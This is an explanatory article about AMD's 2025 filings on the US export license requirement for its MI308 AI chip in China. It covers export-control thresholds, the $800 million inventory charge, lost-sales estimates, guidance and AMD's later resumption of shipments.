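# AMD's first-quarter 2025 filing on the MI308 export license and its expected losses

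## The MI308 and the April 2025 license requirement

In April 2025 the United States government began to require a license for exports to China of the MI308, an artificial intelligence chip from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). AMD told investors on April 16 that the requirement might lead to charges of up to about $800 million for goods and orders that it no longer expected to turn into sales. On its first-quarter earnings call on May 6, AMD estimated that the requirement would reduce its sales by about $700 million in the second quarter and about $1.5 billion in all of 2025. AMD could still export the chip to China if the government approved a license, and it said that it expected to apply.

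Most of what AMD wrote about the license requirement is in two documents, a Form 8-K and a Form 10-Q. A company with shares listed in the United States files a Form 10-Q with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after each of the first three quarters of its year, with unaudited accounts and a list of the risks it faces. Between those reports, it files a Form 8-K when something important happens. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) covers the license requirement in four sentences. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2025), for the quarter that ended on March 29, repeats them with small changes in a note to the accounts and adds a longer passage in the section on risks.

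### The chip and the case for controlling it

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. These operations make up most of the work of training an AI model and of running the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Many accelerators, including AMD's, developed from graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD sells its accelerators under the name Instinct, and AMD (2025) described the MI308 (also written MI308X) as a data center GPU in its second-quarter results release. Data center products, which include server processors as well as accelerators, brought in $3.7 billion of AMD's $7.4 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2025.

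The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained its reasons for restricting advanced chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It had first restricted such chips in October 2022. BIS argues that advanced chips are used to train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also says China wants the chips as part of an effort to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

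### The thresholds of October 2023

AMD's 10-Q briefly describes the 2023 rule, which requires a license for products in two export classes, 3A090 (chips) and 4A090 (computers that contain them), when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of three groups of countries. BIS assigns countries to these groups over national security (D:1), missile proliferation (D:4) or a US arms embargo (D:5). China is a D:5 country. Because the rule covers parent companies, a Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. For D:5 destinations, BIS generally presumed it would deny the license. According to AMD, the rule prevented it from shipping certain Instinct chips and certain Versal chips, which are programmable, to China without a license.

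Whether a chip falls into class 3A090 depends on two numbers. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-then-add pairs the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each pair as two operations. A chip with a datasheet speed of 300 teraflops (trillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers has a MacTOPS of 150 and a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts. The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the total area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies made with advanced manufacturing processes.

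| Class | TPP | Performance density | Data center chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | license |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | license |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 25 days' notice to BIS, which may object |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 25 days' notice to BIS, which may object |

The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting around the controls by combining many small chips into something as powerful as one restricted chip, as lawyers explained in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

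A designer can keep a chip outside the table by cutting its arithmetic speed, spreading the arithmetic over more silicon, or both. For example, according to TechNode's *Intel reveals modified-for-China Gaudi 3 AI chips with a 92% performance drop* (2024), the versions of Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator for China would offer 148 teraflops at 16 bits, like the H20 that Nvidia sold to China. TechNode compared that speed with the 4,800 line, which looks like an error by a factor of two. By the BIS formula, the chip scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half of 4,800 and just under 2,400, where the lower band begins. Because that score is still above 1,600, the chip must also have a density below 3.2 to stay outside 3A090 altogether, which takes more than 740 square millimeters of silicon.

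Neither number measures how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory or with other chips. The 2022 rule included a test of connection speed, but BIS dropped it in 2023 (National Law Review, 2023). Intel could therefore remove about nine tenths of the Gaudi 3's arithmetic performance and still offer 128 gigabytes of memory running at 3.7 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China*. Such a chip is useful for inference because a model generating text has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, and the memory is often the bottleneck.

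It is harder to say how the MI308 itself came in under the thresholds, because its TPP is unknown. AMD's two filings give no figures for its speed, die area, memory or connections, and AMD does not appear to have published a specification sheet. In the trade press, Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut* (2025) reports that AMD and Nvidia both designed GPUs specifically to meet the US limits. The 10-Q supports this indirectly. A new license requirement would have been pointless for a chip that already needed a license, and AMD mentions the 25-day notice only for Versal chips, which suggests that the MI308 was outside both bands. AMD probably had to reduce the chip's performance sharply. The MI325X, another AMD Instinct chip, has a TPP of 20,800 according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. A chip of that power would have to lose more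 than three quarters of its TPP to get under 4,800, and nearly nine tenths to get under 2,400.

### What changed in April 2025

BIS left the table unchanged and seems to have imposed the license requirement through an "is informed" letter, which is quicker. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, explains how these letters work. A BIS official writes privately to a company to inform it of an unacceptable risk, such as a buyer diverting its product to a forbidden use. Under BIS regulations, that notice is enough to require the company to get a license for the sales in question. The firm wrote that the requirements "appear" to rest on such letters, and thought BIS likely chose them to act fast and to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling chips while it worked on a new policy.

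According to Nvidia's own 8-K (Nvidia, 2025), the government told the company on April 9 that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), to the other D:5 countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. On April 14 the government added that the requirement would stay in place indefinitely.

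The Commerce Department commented publicly late on April 15. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, by Nellis and Freifeld for Reuters, reports that a spokesperson named the MI308 alongside the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) gives a fuller version of the statement, in which the department was issuing "new export licensing requirements on the Nvidia H20, AMD MI308, and their equivalents."

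AMD disclosed much less than Nvidia about how it learned of the restriction. It wrote that on April 15 it had "completed its initial assessment" of a new license requirement, and that the requirement applied to the MI308. AMD did not disclose in either of its filings when or how the government contacted it, or any technical limit. It probably received a letter like Nvidia's, but this is an inference. The list of countries and companies in AMD's 8-K matches Nvidia's almost word for word, and the department announced the two restrictions together.

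Numbers for the technical limits reached the public through a third chipmaker. Intel told its clients that a chip would need a license for China if it met any of these conditions:

- total memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more;
- input-output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more;
- a sum of the two of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more.

investingLive and TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) both carried these figures, but they are not independent of each other, since both relied on a Reuters summary of one Financial Times report. The figures also fit awkwardly with Nvidia's filing. Nvidia put the bar at the level of the H20, while the Financial Times reported that the H20 far exceeds Intel's limits. BIS may have given the companies different terms, or one of the descriptions may be loose. Either way the test had moved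 from arithmetic to the movement of data, which was what the 2023 thresholds had left out. Memory speed later entered the published rules as well: in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second one condition for case-by-case review of license applications for China.

### The government's reason and AMD's objection

Nvidia said in its filing that the government imposed the H20 license requirement because the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. The United States has restricted sales of chips for that use since 2022. Nellis and Freifeld explained that the H20's fast links to memory and other chips could make it useful in a supercomputer despite its modest computing speed. They also cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which argued that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in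 a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of existing controls.

No comparable public argument exists for the MI308. The Commerce Department said only that it was acting on the president's directive to safeguard "national and economic security," and AMD's filings do not mention supercomputers. If the MI308 also combined reduced computing performance with fast memory, the reasoning about the H20 would apply to it too. That is plausible, but without published specifications it remains a guess.

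AMD objected in the risk section of its 10-Q that US restrictions hurt its sales in China, make it easier for Chinese competitors to develop and sell their own chips, and so reduce the need for AMD's products. It gave no figures. Companies write risk sections to warn investors of what might go wrong, so the passage is weak evidence that Chinese rivals were gaining. BIS had already heard this worry in comments on its 2022 rule, when a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap that American companies left. BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes, and that it meant to keep its own as focused as possible. The government was largely talking about what Chinese buyers could do with the chips now, while AMD was talking about who would be selling to them in a few years.

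In the same passage, AMD warned investors that even a new product below the licensing thresholds might not succeed, because BIS might not agree that it was exempt or future rules might cover it. AMD then reported the new license requirement on the MI308, which illustrates the risk. A company that designs a chip to fit under a limit has no protection if the government changes the limit, and it may already have built inventory by then. AMD also cautioned that licenses might not come in time or at all, and that BIS could attach conditions AMD would be unable or unwilling to meet.

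### Dates of the disclosures

- **March 29, 2025:** AMD's first quarter ends, before the new requirement.
- **April 15:** AMD completes its initial assessment of the requirement.
- **April 16:** AMD signs and files the 8-K.
- **May 6:** AMD holds its first-quarter results call, and its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, signs the 10-Q.
- **May 7:** AMD apparently files the 10-Q with the SEC; the document itself bears only the date of signing.

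## The $800 million charge in AMD's filings

### One estimate in two wordings

In its 8-K, AMD said it expected that the license requirement could lead to charges of "up to approximately $800 million in inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves." In the 10-Q it signed three weeks later, AMD removed "up to" and "purchase commitments," giving the possible charges as "approximately $800 million in inventory and related reserves." Purchase commitments are binding orders that AMD must pay for even if it no longer wants the goods. A reserve is the amount by which a company lowers the recorded value of goods that may not sell for what they cost.

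AMD used the shorter wording all three times it mentioned the charge in the 10-Q: in Note 14 to the accounts, in a risk passage about orders and shipments, and in the risk passage about export rules. The company gave no reason for either change.

The 10-Q dropped the words "up to," so the $800 million became an estimate that the final charge could exceed rather than a ceiling. AMD kept the word "may," which still described the charge as only a possibility. But on the day it signed the 10-Q, AMD also included the full $800 million in its second-quarter forecast, which lowered its expected gross margin from about 54% to 43%. By then, AMD evidently thought the charge was very likely.

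The missing purchase commitments are harder to explain. AMD may have taken delivery of some of the goods by May or agreed new terms with suppliers, either of which would have reduced that part of the charge. Or it may have thought that "related reserves" already covered losses on orders. The second explanation seems more likely, because the total had not changed and AMD's May 6 results release used the shorter wording while describing the charge as the one it had "previously disclosed" in the 8-K.

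### Why the first-quarter accounts show no charge

The license requirement arrived after AMD's first quarter had ended but before AMD issued the quarter's accounts in May. Accountants call an event that falls in this gap a subsequent event. The US accounting standard on the subject, ASC 855, divides such events into two kinds:

- **Recognized events** give further evidence of a condition that already existed when the quarter ended, and the company must adjust its accounts for them. For example, a customer that owed money in March after months of financial trouble might go bankrupt in April. The debt was already doubtful in March, so the loss belongs in the first quarter.
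- **Nonrecognized events** come from a condition that arose after the quarter ended, such as a fire that destroys a warehouse in April. The company leaves its figures alone. If readers would be misled without knowing of the event, it describes the event in a note and estimates the financial effect, or explains that it cannot.

AMD treated the license requirement as a nonrecognized event, so it described the requirement in Note 14 without changing its first-quarter figures. The note also covers AMD's purchase of the server company ZT Systems and a tax ruling worth about $900 million.

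Inventory can be a difficult case under this standard because goods often lose their value gradually. The accounting firm PwC advises that a later event affecting inventory belongs in the earlier accounts if it is the culmination of conditions that had existed for a relatively long time. The United States had been tightening its chip controls since 2022, but that is weak grounds for treating the MI308 this way. Until the government acted in April, AMD could apparently sell the chip to China without a license, so the controls gave it no reason to value its stock below cost. When a clear triggering event happens after the quarter ends, PwC advises writing the inventory down in the period of the event. For AMD that was the second quarter, when it recorded the charge.

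Nvidia's first quarter ended later than AMD's, on April 27, so the notice it received on April 9 fell inside the quarter, and Nvidia (2025) recorded its charge there. Because Nvidia's first-quarter profit includes its charge and AMD's does not, the companies' first-quarter results are a poor guide to which of them the restrictions hurt more.

### How unsold chips become a charge

The 10-Q shows how a chip company can end up with hundreds of millions of dollars of goods it cannot sell. AMD outsources all of its silicon wafer production and relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for its more advanced GPUs. An advanced chip takes months to make, so AMD has to order wafers and parts well before it ships anything, partly based on customers' estimates of their needs.

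AMD's customers can cancel their orders much more easily than AMD can cancel its commitments to suppliers. Customers can generally cancel an order for a standard product more than 30 days before shipment without a significant fee. AMD's reported purchase commitments, by contrast, include only orders that it cannot cancel at all or can cancel only by paying a significant penalty. It has also paid some suppliers in advance. If demand disappears, AMD is left with unsold goods and still has to pay its suppliers. This usually happens when customers change their plans, but in this case the government stopped the shipments.

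The accounting then depends on how far along the goods are. A company records finished and part-made chips at what it has spent on them. It compares that cost with their net realizable value, which is the price it expects to get minus the remaining costs of finishing and selling them. If that value is lower, the company writes the goods down to it and records the difference as an expense, which immediately reduces its profit. PwC recommends grouping materials that go into only one product with that product for this test, so they can be written down along with it.

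Goods the company has ordered but not yet received are not in its inventory. If the order is binding and the goods will be worth less than their price, the company still has to record the expected loss before delivery.

An invented example shows how these pieces add up. A company makes a chip for one country, where it expects to sell it for $10,000. Each chip costs $6,000 to make. A new rule then blocks the sales, and the company has three things on its hands:

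- It has 1,000 finished chips, which it thinks it can sell elsewhere for $1,000 each after selling costs.
- It has 500 part-made chips, on which it has spent $4,000 each. Finishing one would cost another $2,000 and bring in only $1,000, so it scraps them for nothing.
- It has a binding order for 500 sets of parts at $3,000 a set. It can use some of the parts in other products, which makes each set worth $1,000.

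| Invented example | Spent or owed | Recoverable | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | $6.0 million | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Part-made chips | $2.0 million | $0 | $2.0 million |
| Binding order for parts | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | $9.5 million | $1.5 million | $8.0 million |

The $8 million charge measures money the company has already spent or promised and will not get back. It differs from lost sales, which are the $20 million the company had expected to receive for these 2,000 chips.

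After a write-down, the lower value becomes the cost of the goods. US rules generally do not let a company raise it again if the market recovers. International rules let a company reverse a write-down, up to its original amount. AnalystNotes' *Describe the implications of valuing inventory at net realisable value*, a study guide for finance students, shows such a reversal with a small example.

Even under US rules, a company can benefit later if it sells the goods for more than their new cost. Suppose the company in the example gets a license the following year and sells its 1,000 finished chips for $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. Their recorded cost is now only $1 million, so the company makes a gross profit of $9 million, where it would have made $4 million without the write-down. The extra $5 million offsets the earlier charge. An unusually profitable quarter can therefore follow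 a large write-down even if the company sells the chips at the price it always planned.

The hardest part of the estimate for AMD was probably predicting whether it would get licenses. A chip that AMD could soon ship to China under a license would still be worth its full price. A large write-down makes sense only if AMD thought it would probably not get licenses in time, or could not count on them. In its notes, AMD lists inventory valuation among the areas where management uses subjective judgment, but it did not disclose what it assumed about licenses.

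### The size of the charge

The 10-Q gives several figures to set beside the $800 million:

| AMD, first quarter of 2025 | Amount | $800 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Total inventories | $6,416 million | 12% |
| of which work in process | $4,498 million | 18% |
| Unconditional purchase commitments | $8,248 million | 10% |
| Operating income for the quarter | $806 million | 99% |

The charge was very large compared with AMD's earnings, though modest compared with what the company owned and had ordered. If the license requirement had come three weeks earlier and AMD had recorded the same charge in the first quarter, its operating income would have fallen from $806 million to about $6 million. Much of the charge probably required no new spending, since AMD had already bought or made many of the goods.

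About 70% of AMD's inventory was work in process, meaning chips at some stage between raw material and finished product. A part-made chip that AMD designed for China may be worth very little to anyone else, but AMD may be able to use some materials in other products if it has not yet built them into a chip. AMD's inventories rose by $682 million during the quarter, which it attributed mainly to growing production of data center products. Some of that increase may have been MI308s, but AMD did not break it down.

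The shares in the table are only rough guides. AMD measured its inventories and commitments on March 29, and both would have changed by the time it estimated the charge. The commitments also include multi-year contracts for cloud services, software and technology licenses, which are unrelated to the MI308. AMD had to pay most of the total, $5,605 million, before the end of 2025, though.

### Nvidia's estimate and its final charge

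Nvidia published a very similarly worded estimate for its H20 chip shortly before AMD's 8-K. Nvidia expected "up to approximately $5.5 billion" of charges for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. On May 28 it reported a charge of $4.5 billion, about 18% below that ceiling.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the difference arose because the company had been able to reuse certain materials. She also said that the H20 had no market outside China and that the new controls gave Nvidia no grace period to sell its inventory. The charge covered inventory and purchase obligations for orders Nvidia received before April 9.

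This experience shows why a company might write "up to" in a first estimate. Within days of a new restriction, it can count its stock and orders, but it may need weeks to work out which parts it can use elsewhere. AMD had three weeks between its 8-K and its 10-Q, which may be why it dropped the phrase. Its estimate also proved more accurate than Nvidia's. In August, AMD reported charges of about $800 million for the second quarter.

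Nvidia's charge was more than five times as large as AMD's, but Nvidia could absorb it more easily. The charge reduced Nvidia's operating income for the quarter by about a sixth, to $21.6 billion. AMD expected a charge almost equal to its entire operating income for the first quarter.

Nvidia also disclosed more about the sales behind its charge. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter, before the requirement arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Investors could use those figures to compare the charge with the business Nvidia was losing.

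### What AMD left out of the 10-Q

In its 10-Q, AMD did not disclose how many MI308s it had sold, how much of its inventory they made up, or how the $800 million was split between goods in stock and goods on order. It reported that international sales were 66% of its revenue but did not give a separate figure for China.

AMD also did not name the MI308 in the management discussion, the part of a 10-Q in which executives explain the company's results and finances. The closest it came was to include the extent of the impact of US export restrictions in a long list of forward-looking statements at the start. The license requirement came after the quarter ended, but that does not explain the omission, because AMD discussed its purchase of ZT Systems there at some length and that deal also closed after the quarter ended.

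The 10-Q estimates what AMD might lose on chips it had already made or ordered, but not the sales it expected to lose because of the restriction. The risk section warns that the restriction could hurt AMD's revenue and results, without saying by how much. AMD gave figures for the lost sales on its results call the same day.

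## The lost-sales estimates and the guidance of May 2025

### Who gave the figures

On May 6, AMD gave its two estimates of lost sales only in spoken remarks by Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, as she presented the second-quarter forecast. According to *Earnings call transcript* (2025), which Investing.com produced with the help of AI, she said that the forecast included an estimated $700 million reduction in revenue because of the license requirement, and she put the effect on the whole of 2025 at approximately $1.5 billion. AMD's results release (AMD, 2025) includes the forecast and the charge but neither estimate. Both estimates are also missing from the outlook slide in AMD's *Q1 2025 Financial Results* (2025), the presentation that accompanied the call.

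Lisa Su, the chief executive, had spoken before Hu and mentioned the export controls without giving a figure. She later repeated the $700 million figure in response to a question from Joshua Buchalter of the investment bank TD Cowen. When Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked about the rest of the year, she cited the $1.5 billion that "Jean mentioned" and explained when it would affect AMD.

News reports often credit the estimates to Su alone. For example, heise online's *Tighter US exports cost AMD 1.5 billion US dollars* attributes the full-year figure to her, while the Taipei Times (2025) more safely attributes both figures to the company. The mistake probably arose because many reports included Su's explanation of the timing.

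### How the forecast left out the MI308

AMD expected second-quarter revenue of about $7.4 billion, plus or minus $300 million. This forecast already excluded the $700 million that AMD expected to lose because of the license requirement. Hu's statement that it "includes" a reduction was ambiguous, but Su told Buchalter "we have taken out that revenue." Adding the $700 million back gives about $8.1 billion, a figure AMD did not publish. Hu said $7.4 billion would be 27% more than a year earlier; $8.1 billion would have been about 39% more.

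Even without the MI308, the forecast was above the $7.23 billion that analysts expected on average, according to Bloomberg Law's *AMD's Rosy Sales Outlook Overshadowed by China Trade Concerns* (2025). The comparison is hard to interpret because AMD had disclosed the license requirement three weeks earlier, and some analysts had probably already lowered their forecasts by amounts they had to guess.

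Growth in AMD's other businesses was offsetting the lost MI308 sales. Hu expected sales of PC and gaming chips to rise by a double-digit percentage from the first quarter, and data center sales to fall because the forecast excluded the MI308. At an investor event on June 3, recorded in *AMD at Bank of America Conference* (2025), she put both changes in the high teens. The $700 million was 19% of first-quarter data center revenue, so without the license requirement, data center sales would have been about flat.

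AMD came closest to explaining the size of the second-quarter sales loss at the June event, where Matt Ramsay, its head of investor relations, said it had planned for "a bit more of a China heavy quarter." Western customers were between products because AMD was about to launch its next accelerators, the MI350 series, about a quarter earlier than planned. Chinese demand then rose further with the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The $700 million loss was therefore unusually high for one quarter. At that rate AMD would have lost $2.1 billion in sales over the last three quarters of 2025, but its own estimate was $1.5 billion.

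### The margin forecast

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold. The $800 million charge took AMD's second-quarter forecast from about 54% to 43%:

- 54% of $7.4 billion is a gross profit of about $4.0 billion.
- Subtracting the $0.8 billion charge leaves $3.2 billion.
- $3.2 billion is 43% of $7.4 billion.

The charge accounts for the whole drop of 11 percentage points. heise online attributed the drop partly to the missing sales, but AMD had already excluded those sales from the $7.4 billion it used to calculate both percentages.

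Both percentages are non-GAAP figures, meaning they depart from generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules. Companies often publish such figures to leave out costs they consider unrepresentative. AMD's figures exclude employees' stock awards and the gradual write-off of intangible assets it acquired with other companies, among other things. AMD could have excluded the $800 million charge as well. In the first quarter of 2024 it excluded a $65 million inventory loss after an incident at a contract manufacturer, and its outlook slide called the new charge "one-time." AMD instead included the charge in its headline forecast of 43%, which made the forecast look worse, and did not explain why. It printed the 54% next to the 43%, which showed investors what the margin would be without the write-down.

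AMD did not forecast earnings per share, but the slide lists operating expenses of $2.3 billion, $5 million of net interest and other expense, a 13% tax rate and 1.64 billion shares. Together with the revenue and margin forecasts, these figures imply non-GAAP earnings of about $0.47 a share with the charge and $0.90 without it.

### What the analysts asked

After the $700 million in lost sales in the second quarter, about $800 million of the $1.5 billion remained, and Arcuri asked whether all of it would fall in the third quarter or some in the fourth. Su answered that the "vast majority" would fall in the third quarter, with very little in the fourth. AMD had always planned for its fourth-quarter accelerator sales to come mainly from the MI350 series, which it would sell outside China.

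This $800 million has nothing to do with the charge of the same size. AMD's figures that day included both:

| Amount | What it measures | When |
|---|---|---|
| About $800 million | Charge for inventory and related reserves | Second quarter |
| About $700 million | Lost sales | Second quarter |
| About $800 million | Lost sales | Mostly third quarter |

Several analysts asked whether AMD's accelerator business could still grow. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research asked about the second and third quarters. (Investing.com's transcript attributes his questions to Arcuri, but AllMind's *AMD Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) attributes them to him.) Su said data center GPU sales would not grow year on year in the second quarter, given the $700 million in lost sales, but she expected growth in the third and fourth. For the full year she still expected growth in the "strong double digits," from more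 than $5 billion in 2024, and she called the restriction a headwind that was "well contained."

The Next Platform's *China Export Controls Whack AMD Datacenter GPU Business* (2025) subtracted the $1.5 billion from its own model of AMD's accelerator sales, which cut the year's forecast from $7.61 billion to $6.11 billion and growth from 51.5% to 21.6%. Su's phrase "strong double digits" could describe either growth rate, so AMD could lose more than half of its expected growth in accelerators without changing its public forecast.

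Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether the gross margin would return to 54% or more in the second half of the year. Hu expected it to improve slightly, partly because the MI308's margin was at the low end for AMD's data center GPUs. In June she added that these GPUs have a lower margin than the company as a whole. Losing MI308 sales would therefore raise AMD's average margin a little while reducing its profit.

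The Next Platform had argued instead that AMD was losing an especially profitable part of its accelerator business, because chips cut down for China sell at relatively high prices while large American buyers get steep discounts. Hu's statement is better evidence, since she could see the MI308's costs and prices. The Next Platform could still be right about the prices if the chip was expensive to make for the performance AMD was allowed to sell.

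Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how much of the roughly $500 billion market that AMD foresaw for AI accelerators was in China. Su did not give a share, but said that AMD had always expected some limits on selling leading-edge GPUs there and had allowed for them in the $500 billion. Her next sentence in Investing.com's transcript is "So I think that dramatically changes the TAM" (total addressable market), but AllMind's version has "I don't think." AllMind's wording must be right, because the other contradicts what she had just said. *AMD Tops Q1 Expectations with Soaring AI Chip Momentum* (zhangxinyue, 2025), a news report, also quotes Su as saying that the controls would not alter the $500 billion.

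### Why the charge and the lost sales should not be added

It is tempting to add the $800 million charge to the $1.5 billion of lost sales and conclude that the license requirement cost AMD $2.3 billion. That would count the cost of the chips twice. Suppose AMD had spent $0.8 billion on chips that it expected to sell for $1.5 billion, and could then neither sell them nor use them for anything else:

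| Illustration | Original plan | Sales blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| Cost of the chips | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Profit | $0.7 billion | −$0.8 billion |

AMD planned a profit of $0.7 billion and instead takes a loss of $0.8 billion, which leaves it $1.5 billion worse off. It pays for the chips in both cases. The first $0.8 billion of planned sales would have covered that cost, but without the sales AMD records it as a charge.

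The result is exactly $1.5 billion only if the chips AMD wrote off were the ones behind the lost sales. In general:

Shortfall in profit = lost sales − planned cost of those sales + charge

If delivering the $1.5 billion of sales would have cost $1.0 billion, and AMD had spent or committed only $0.8 billion of that, it would avoid the other $0.2 billion and the shortfall would be $1.3 billion. If the planned cost was only $0.7 billion, because some of the goods AMD wrote off were meant for sales in 2026, the shortfall in 2025 would be $1.6 billion. The shortfall would reach $2.3 billion only if the chips cost nothing to make.

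AMD never disclosed whether the two amounts matched. The Next Platform wrote that AMD had said the written-down inventory would have produced $1.5 billion in sales, but neither transcript of the call contains such a statement. The publication may have inferred this, and the inference is reasonable. A cost of $0.8 billion on sales of $1.5 billion would mean a gross margin of about 47%, which fits Hu's description of a chip that earned less than AMD's average. The timing also fits, since Hu told Arcuri that AMD had to start making wafers in May for products it would sell in the third and fourth quarters. So by mid-April, AMD had probably built or ordered most of the MI308s it meant to sell through September.

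Press reports confused the similar figures. TrendForce's *AMD Projects a $1.5 billion Sales Hit from Chip Export Curbs* repeated reports that AMD had absorbed $800 million of costs in the first quarter and expected to lose another $700 million of revenue in the second. Their sum matches the $1.5 billion in the headline only by coincidence, since one is a cost and the other is revenue. The $800 million charge also belonged to the second quarter. heise online similarly wrongly described Nvidia's expected $5.5 billion charge as lost turnover.

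### What AMD did not disclose about the estimates

AMD had not published its plan for the MI308, so outsiders had to rely on the company's estimates of what it would have sold without the license requirement. Hu did not explain on the call how AMD had arrived at either estimate. AMD could have based them on firm orders, customers' forecasts or its own view of Chinese demand, which differ greatly in reliability. Even without the requirement, customers might have canceled their orders, and the surge in demand that followed DeepSeek's success might not have lasted until September.

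First-quarter sales of the MI308 would have been the obvious check on the lost-sales estimates. Arya asked for the figure, but Su answered only the other parts of his question. Hu then added that two other accelerators, the MI325 and MI300, had made up most of AMD's data center GPU revenue, which means that the MI308 brought in less than half.

That limit is too loose to test the $700 million, because AMD did not disclose the total either. The Next Platform estimated it at $1.16 billion. Rasgon thought it could not have been more than about $1.4 billion, and Arcuri said many analysts had expected $1.7 billion or more. Half of each figure is between about $0.6 billion and $0.9 billion. First-quarter MI308 sales could have been close to the $700 million that AMD expected to lose in the second quarter, or far below it.

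Hu also did not say what the full-year estimate assumed about licenses. Her second-quarter forecast excluded MI308 sales, and the $1.5 billion estimate probably assumed none in the third quarter either. If the government approved licenses before the end of the year, AMD might still make some of those sales later than planned.

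## What AMD lost and later recovered

AMD recorded the $800 million charge in the second quarter of 2025, sold no MI308s to China in the third, and began shipping them there again in the fourth. The table compares AMD's forecasts with its results. Each revenue forecast is the midpoint of a range of plus or minus $300 million.

| Quarter | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue | MI308 sales to China | MI308 charge or release |
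|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $7.4 billion | $7.7 billion | no figure | $800 million charge |
| Q3 2025 | $8.7 billion | $9.2 billion | none | none reported |
| Q4 2025 | $9.6 billion | $10.3 billion | about $390 million | $360 million release |
| Q1 2026 | $9.8 billion | $10.3 billion | about $100 million forecast, no result given | none reported |
| Q2 2026 | $11.2 billion | $11.5 billion | no figure | none reported |

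### The second-quarter profit

AMD's forecast for the second quarter of 2025 was accurate. Revenue was near the top of its predicted range, and non-GAAP gross margin matched its forecast of 43%. Non-GAAP earnings were $0.48 a share, a cent more than the May guidance implied. Data center revenue fell from $3.7 billion to $3.2 billion, a smaller drop than Hu had expected in June.

Under GAAP, AMD made an operating loss of $134 million. Without the charge it would have made an operating profit of about $666 million. Yet its net income was $872 million, 23% more than in the first quarter:

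| Second quarter of 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$134 million |
| Interest expense | −$38 million |
| Other income | +$98 million |
| **Loss before tax** | **−$74 million** |
| Tax benefit | +$834 million |
| Share of profit from an investment | +$8 million |
| Discontinued operations | +$104 million |
| **Net income** | **$872 million** |

Most of the tax benefit came from an Internal Revenue Service ruling on dual consolidated losses, which are losses that a company might be able to deduct in two countries. AMD had held a reserve in case it owed more tax on these losses, and it released the reserve after the IRS granted it relief in April 2025. Note 14 of AMD's first-quarter 10-Q lists both the ruling and the license requirement.

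AMD estimated the benefit at about $900 million in Note 14 and later recorded $853 million, which accounted for all but $19 million of the quarter's net income. Without the benefit, AMD would have had a tax expense of $19 million. Without income from discontinued operations (the ZT Systems manufacturing business that AMD was selling) as well, it would have lost $85 million.

The tax ruling was unrelated to the MI308, and the benefit and the charge were similar in size and fell in the same quarter only by coincidence. AMD's non-GAAP net income is a better measure of the damage because it includes the charge but excludes the tax benefit. It fell by about half, from $1,566 million in the first quarter to $781 million in the second.

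### How sales to China resumed

In August, AMD left the MI308 out of its third-quarter forecast because the government was still reviewing its license applications. AMD (2025) confirmed in November that it had sold no MI308s to China in the third quarter. Its total revenue still exceeded the top of the forecast range, and its non-GAAP gross margin returned to 54%.

By then the government had approved some shipments. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on November 4 that AMD had "waivers" to ship the MI308 but was leaving the chip out of its fourth-quarter forecast as well. The waivers were evidently export licenses, since AMD wrote in its 2025 annual report (Form 10-K) that the government had granted "some licenses," which allowed it to ship to "certain China-based customers."

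The 10-K also suggests why AMD was cautious in November. It states that MI308 sales depend on customer demand, China's import control rules and AMD's ability to obtain licenses. An American license meets only the last of these conditions.

AMD began shipping MI308 chips to China before the end of 2025 and reported about $390 million in revenue from them for the fourth quarter (AMD, 2026). On the results call, Su credited the newer MI350 series with leading the quarter's record Instinct revenue, then mentioned "some revenue" from the MI308 sales to China (AllMind AI, *AMD Q4 2025 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*).

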